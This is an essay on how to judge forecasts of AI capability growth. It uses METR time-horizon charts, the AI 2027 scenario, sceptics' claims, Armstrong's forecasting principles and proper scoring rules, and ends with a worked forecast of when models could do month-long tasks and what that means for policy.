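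How accurate a forecast looks can depend far more on when it is graded than on the shape of its curve. Another commenter in the same thread read the scenario's superexponential curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. If we draw an exponential from 15 minutes to the forecast four hours, progress up to then was about 21% of the predicted pace. But Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, by Naam's reading of METR's chart. That took twelve months instead of the scenario's nine, or about 74% of the predicted pace.

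An overall pace is an average of such ratios, so it depends on which measures the grader includes and how the grader weights them. AI may be speeding up AI research more than the scenario forecast, and this speedup drives the scenario's later chapters. Mowshowitz reads METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI's contribution a factor of about 1.7.

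That comparison is much less reliable than the one for time horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment nevertheless changed minds, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's conclusion that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

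### Panels and moving dates

Larger groups have also underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of AI experts and experienced forecasters, and one panel forecast a score of 14% on a coding benchmark where models went on to score 33%. The odds of success were about three times what the panel expected. To judge how bad that forecast was, we would need to know the score when it was made and how fast scores had been rising, because extrapolating the trend might have done no better.

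Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are harder to grade because it has not clearly happened. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted dates have at times moved later even while models were beating expectations on tests. Part of that movement can occur without forecasters deciding they had been too optimistic. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of general AI in each year that begins without it. The median wait is then 6.6 years. If a year passes without general AI, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date moves a year later even though the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance has not changed.

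Forecast dates can't move earlier in this way without new evidence or a new reading of the old. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that many people, including the AI Futures Project, re-evaluated their dates after METR's report. He thinks most of them had information that should have changed their dates months before. If he is right, their new dates reflect their earlier inattention as much as the state of AI in November.

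### Forecasts of a wall

Sceptics' forecasts should face the same test. The simplest plateau forecast is that the measure stays where it is. That forecast, made for the 50% horizon in March 2025, would have been wrong by a factor of 12 within a year, compared with a factor of four for the seven-month trend. The logistic curve of Ge and colleagues failed in the month they published it.

The best-known sceptical slogan, the title of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, is harder to grade. People often cite METR's chart against the essay. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that it was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning bigger models with more data, and that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. The distinction is fair, but it means a chart of finished systems can't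 show whether he was right. Testing his claim would require comparing models with and without those tools.

Marcus also compares believers in the trend to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college. We know that babies stop because we have seen adults, but we have no similar evidence of where AI progress will level off. He is surely right that the horizon won't double forever, but a forecast that growth will end at some unspecified time is compatible with any chart. He made a more useful forecast that Mythos Preview would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. A result could prove that forecast wrong because it specifies a model, a test and a number. The result would not show whether progress had stalled, because a score of 15% could be part of a flat trend or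 a steep one.

Some sceptical forecasts did well. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the commenter who had read the *AI 2027* curve could not see how any model would reach eight times that by the end of 2025, and none did. The forecast held up because it ruled out a specific increase by a set date and made no claim about later years.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate of the rate was about the same, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast also covers 2027.

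Another reason economists have given for a plateau is that AI researchers will run short of computing power for experiments, however much labour AI adds. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strong form of this view, in which more labour makes little difference. He thinks the speed-up is no evidence against the more plausible form, in which the shortage starts to matter later. According to Infobae, METR said that it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but that it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

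### Right about the test, wrong about the work

A forecaster can predict a measure correctly and still be wrong about what follows from it. Moravec's projection of the price of computing held up well, but the robots he expected it to lead to did not arrive on time. METR's tasks and OpenAI's research records provide a more recent example.

Extending the seven-month trend to October 2026 gives a 50% horizon of about seven hours. Opus 4.6 had already passed that on METR's benchmark in February, so the forecast was far too low for the benchmark. But the success rates OpenAI published for October imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for unaided work at a leading laboratory, about a third of the forecast.

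Some of that gap may exist because METR used newcomers to time its tasks. But the gap's direction is consistent with Epoch AI's finding, in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), that even the top models on its index fell short of its standard for employees.

Forecasters therefore also have to predict how the test relates to the work, and that prediction has its own error. Suppose a forecaster can predict the benchmark horizon to within a factor of two, but the ratio of benchmark to real-world horizons is uncertain by a factor of ten. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, so the forecast of real work is uncertain by a factor of about 11, and predicting the benchmark perfectly would only reduce that to ten.

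## What a forecast must state before its curve counts as evidence

A rising curve is evidence for a conclusion only if it would probably have looked different had the conclusion been false. Urban's drawing of intelligence isn't evidence, because he could have drawn it whatever the truth was. METR's line is evidence that models now finish longer software tasks than they did in 2023, but not that they will soon run companies. Charts usually lack the information a reader needs to see which conclusions they support.

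Forecasters in other fields have identified much of that information. Armstrong and Green (2017) recount that in the mid-1990s, 39 forecasting researchers and 123 expert reviewers collected what was known about forecasting methods and summarised it in 139 principles. Armstrong (2001), in *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, lists the principles with the evidence for each, which ranges from many experiments to common sense. Practitioners and academics who saw early versions agreed with most of the principles but reported that few people followed them.

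For a capability chart, seven requirements matter most.

| What the forecaster must state | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| The quantity, with its unit and zero | People agree on a forecast but mean different things by it |
| The data points, their error ranges and the rule for including models | Noise or selection looks like a trend |
| Why the conclusion doesn't depend on the axis, or why this axis is the right one | The shape of a scale passes for a fact about AI |
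| How rival curves did on held-out data | A curve wins because it fits the past |
| A date, a probability and a result that would count against the forecast | No result can ever contradict it |
| Separate evidence for the step from the measure to its consequence | The forecaster is right about the test and wrong about the work |
| Which other charts agree, and what tasks and methods they share | The same evidence counts twice |

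### Naming the quantity

*Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the example of forecasting the number of poor Americans. Analysts who define poverty by income conclude that the number is rising, while those who define it by consumption conclude that it is falling. Their forecasts can contradict each other even if both groups extend their own trend line correctly.

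The price of petrol in the United States rose steadily from 1962 to 1981 in current dollars. After adjustment for inflation, most of the rise disappears except in the last three years, when oil producers were colluding. A forecaster who extended the unadjusted line would have been predicting mostly inflation. A forecast of "AI autonomy" must likewise state what it measures, since running time and task length can rank two agents in opposite orders. If it speaks of doublings, it must also use a scale with a true zero.

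### Data points and the rule for including them

Small errors in a level can cause large errors in the estimated change. If a town of 100,000 people grows by 2,000 and each count can be off by 1%, the measured growth could be anything from about zero to about 4,000. Armstrong cites an example by Alonso in which a forecaster knows today's population to within 1% and understands perfectly how it changes, but the forecast of the change two periods ahead still has an interval of plus or minus 37%.

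Other people can find mistakes only if they have the numbers. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow published data for 1909 to 1949 in which the points up to 1942 lay along a straight line and the points from 1943 onwards lay along a parallel line above it. He spent about half a page explaining this "structural shift", but a year later Hogan showed that it came from arithmetic mistakes. Anyone who explains a bend in an AI chart could also be explaining a mistake, which is harder to catch if the report is redacted.

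The rule for including models matters because a chart of record-holders favours measurements that are too high by chance. If ten equally good models have horizons measured to within a factor of two, with independent errors, the highest estimate will typically be about 1.7 times the true value. METR's errors are partly shared between models, so the real bias is smaller. The bias could still steepen the line if developers release more models each year than the last, because each new record-holder would then come from a larger group.

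Error ranges should also cover the analyst's choices. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry fitted many plausible curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice among these curves.

### Reasons for the axis

A forecaster can often rephrase a conclusion so that it doesn't depend on the choice of axis. "A model will pass a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2027" is equally true or false on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Whether "progress is accelerating" is true can depend on the axis, so a forecaster who claims this needs to give a reason for the one chosen.

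Armstrong advises forecasters to choose a transformation, such as taking logarithms, from theory and what subject experts expect, and considers fit to past data an ineffective guide. Putting the points on a straight line is therefore not a good reason to choose one. In economics, for example, a given percentage change in price often produces the same percentage change in demand whatever the starting price, which justifies logarithms on both axes. AI has little theory of this kind, but a forecaster can still choose an axis that suits the question, such as hours of human work when the question is how much labour a company could save.

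Borrowing a unit from outside the test, as METR does with human time, requires further checks. The Lexile Framework does something similar for reading. Nguyen and Fithian give five questions that such a scale must answer well:

1. Are the tasks representative, so that solving them means a model is capable in the sense we care about?
2. Do one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well, or would more numbers fit much better?
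3. Does the outside unit have an objective meaning that is the same for every task, does it capture what we want, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict which tasks models find difficult?
5. Do equal steps in the unit mean the same thing at every point on the scale?

Most critics of time horizons ask the first three questions. Nguyen and Fithian assume those have good answers and test the last two. METR's tasks do well on the fourth question overall, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes counts against them on both the fourth and the fifth.

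The five questions also apply to units that nobody has tried yet. Nguyen and Fithian think human time may be the wrong unit for robots. Buttoning a shirt takes a person less time than sweeping a large floor, but it may well be harder for a machine.

### Testing rival curves on held-out data

Contrary to common practice, Armstrong advises forecasters not to select a time-series model by how well it fits the past, and not to compare models by *R*². He says strong evidence supports testing models on data that was not used to fit them. For example, a forecaster who fits an exponential, a logistic and a superexponential to all the AI models released up to the end of 2025 can test the three curves on the 2026 releases.

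The held-out data must match the question. Barry's check removes one family of tasks for one model, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing results and repeats this for every family. It tests how success falls with task length. Neither this check nor Nguyen and Fithian's tests can show whether horizons will keep growing exponentially, because they hold back tasks rather than dates.

When several curves remain plausible, the forecaster can combine them. In 30 comparisons that Armstrong summarises, combining forecasts reduced error by an average of 12.5% compared with the typical single method. He recommends starting with equal weights. If a curve never reaches the threshold, the forecaster can't average the dates but can average the probabilities of reaching it by a given date. For example, if three rising curves give probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% and a curve that levels off gives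 0%, the average is 60%.

Armstrong also advises forecasters to predict smaller changes when data are noisy, conditions are unstable or the forecast goes beyond the range of past values. All three conditions apply to AI time horizons. Yet in 2026, forecasters who adjusted the fast trend towards the slower one did worse than those who extended it unchanged. One episode doesn't refute the advice, but a forecaster who applies it to AI should also publish the unadjusted figure, so that others can check whether the adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

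### A probability that others can grade

A prediction that AI "could" do month-long tasks "within a few years" can hardly turn out wrong. One with a date and a probability can receive a score, and the scoring rule should not tempt the forecaster to exaggerate. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect these scores:

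- State 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21
- State 100%: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

The squared-error score is a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Without the squares, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect to score 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. Lower scores are better, so the rule would reward false certainty. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 70% scores 1.2, one who said 99% scores 4.6, and one who said 100% scores infinity.

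Nguyen and Fithian also use a simpler score that resembles a manager's decision about whether to delegate a task to a model. If the manager delegates only when the forecast chance of success is above 80%, the score deducts 0.8 points for each delegated task that fails and 0.2 for each withheld task that would have succeeded. Every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of such scores at different thresholds, so a set of forecasts that does better at every threshold does better under any proper score.

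One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. A useful record includes scores for many forecasts and, for comparison, the same scores for a simple rule such as extending the trend.

### From the measure to the consequence

Armstrong recommends forecasting a causal chain one step at a time, with each forecast using the prediction from the one before. Predicting unemployment from METR's chart takes at least three steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that models reach a month-long horizon on test tasks by a given date, a 50% chance that, if they do, they can also do real month-long projects, and a 30% chance that, if they can, employers replace many workers by that date. The chance of all three is 12%, but a forecaster who looks only at the well-measured first step may feel 80% sure that employers will replace many workers.

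Evidence for the later links must come from outside the curve. Armstrong draws on hiring research, which finds that tests work better when they resemble the job. For AI, this means giving models real tasks in the setting where people normally do them and measuring the result.

Charts can corroborate each other if their errors have different causes. Armstrong gives the example of trade statistics, where one country's recorded exports to another should equal the other's recorded imports from it. Comparing the two records is no check if both officials copied from the same ledger. If a chart is three times as likely to show an acceleration when progress has sped up as when it hasn't, two independent charts that both show one multiply the odds of a real speed-up by nine. If one artefact could have produced the acceleration in both charts, as Lewis suspects of the ECI and the time horizon, the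 second chart adds much less evidence.

### When could AI do a month-long task?

Suppose the best model at the start of December 2026 has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when models will reach one month. Thomas Kwa of METR counts a month as 167 working hours, which is about 2.1 doublings from 40. Models would get there in about 7 months, in July 2027, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in about 14 months, in February 2028, if it doubles every seven. Kwa had extrapolated the long-run trend from the first paper's models and arrived at 2030.

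So far this is a forecast about METR's tasks. Suppose also that a model's horizon on real tasks is a tenth as long as on METR's. Reaching the same horizon on real tasks would then take another 3.3 doublings, which add 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. The dates become July 2028 and January 2030.

The table shows how the faster real-work forecast, July 2028, changes when each assumption fails by itself.

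| Assumption | Requirement it falls under | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A month means 167 working hours | Named quantity | 8 months later if it means all 730 hours in a calendar month |
| The best model's horizon is now 40 hours | Points and error ranges | nearly 4 months later if it is 20 hours |
| The horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Rule for including models | 18 months later if it doubles every seven |
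| Growth stays exponential | Rival curves | earlier if doublings shorten, perhaps never if growth levels off |
| The horizon on real tasks is a tenth as long | Step to the consequence | 6 months earlier if it is a third as long |
| That gap stays constant | Step to the consequence | 8 months later if the gap doubles every year |

The assumption of exponential growth is the hardest to bound. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, the parameter for how quickly doubling times shorten can alone move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The assumption of a constant gap is also doubtful. If the gap doubles every year, the horizon on real tasks doubles every 5.1 months, close to the pace that OpenAI's internal success rates imply for its 50% horizon.

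The forecast meets the axis requirement because a crossing date doesn't change when someone redraws the chart. OpenAI's records partly corroborate the growth rate because their tasks and grading differ from METR's, but like METR's, they depend on estimates of how long tasks take humans.

The forecast must also be specific enough to grade. For example, the forecaster could give a 60% chance that METR will publish a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for some model by the end of 2027. The forecaster should also specify how to grade the forecast if METR has too few long tasks to measure such a horizon, since otherwise a missing measurement would look like a failure of AI. A second forecast, with its own probability, would cover real work, such as the share of month-long projects at a named company that models complete to the employer's standard. Both forecasts fit in a short paragraph, so this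 is a reasonable requirement.

### Decisions that can't wait

Meeting the standard in full could still take years, especially for real work, and governments may have to act sooner. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal, rests partly on the premise that institutions able to govern AI take a long time to build, so governments that wait for the uncertainty to resolve may run out of time. In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Steinhardt (2026) suggests using METR's time horizons to orient strategy. He compares their role to that of the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which together with temperature monitoring became a foundation of climate policy. A defender of the comparison can add that a rough public measure available now may do more good than an excellent one that arrives after the important decisions have been made.

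Steinhardt concedes that the right measure is less obvious for AI than for climate, where carbon dioxide was a natural thing to track because scientists understood how emissions cause warming. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Keeling curve plots a physical quantity, while METR's chart plots a statistical estimate. These differences weaken METR's chart as a basis for saying how much danger a given horizon brings, but they don't mean that governments should ignore it.

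Some decisions need only weak evidence. If a new model does at least as well as the old one on every dangerous task in a test and better on some, regulators have reason to apply at least the same safeguards to it, regardless of how far apart the two models are on any scale. If a model has already broken into a well-defended computer network in a test, its developer has reason to restrict it now, without extrapolating. In Steinhardt's similar example, once satellites could detect methane leaks from oil and gas sites, operators could repair them within days without forecasting future leaks.

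Other precautions make sense under any plausible curve. Suppose a government needs three years to set up an agency that can inspect AI developers, and wants it ready before models can do month-long projects. If it starts in December 2026, the agency will be about 17 months late at the worked forecast's faster rate and less than two months early at the slower one. The government therefore has reason to start by then at either rate, even though the two rates give very different dates for month-long projects. Incident reporting, protection against theft of models and access for outside evaluators are also useful across a wide range of growth rates.

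This reasoning does not extend to every precaution. A long halt to development, or a public investment that pays off only if AI replaces most office work by 2030, could do a lot of harm if the forecast is wrong. The case for such measures depends on the shape of the curve and on how well test results carry over to real work, so their advocates should meet the full standard. So should anyone who wants to dismantle safeguards because a chart seems to have flattened.

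Armstrong recommends that decision makers agree, before they see a forecast, how they will respond to each possible result. He cites hospital administrators who had made no such agreement and ignored independent forecasts of bed needs when they disliked the numbers. A government could, for instance, decide now which inspections will begin if models complete a fixed set of week-long tasks, and which will end if models still fail most of those tasks two years later.
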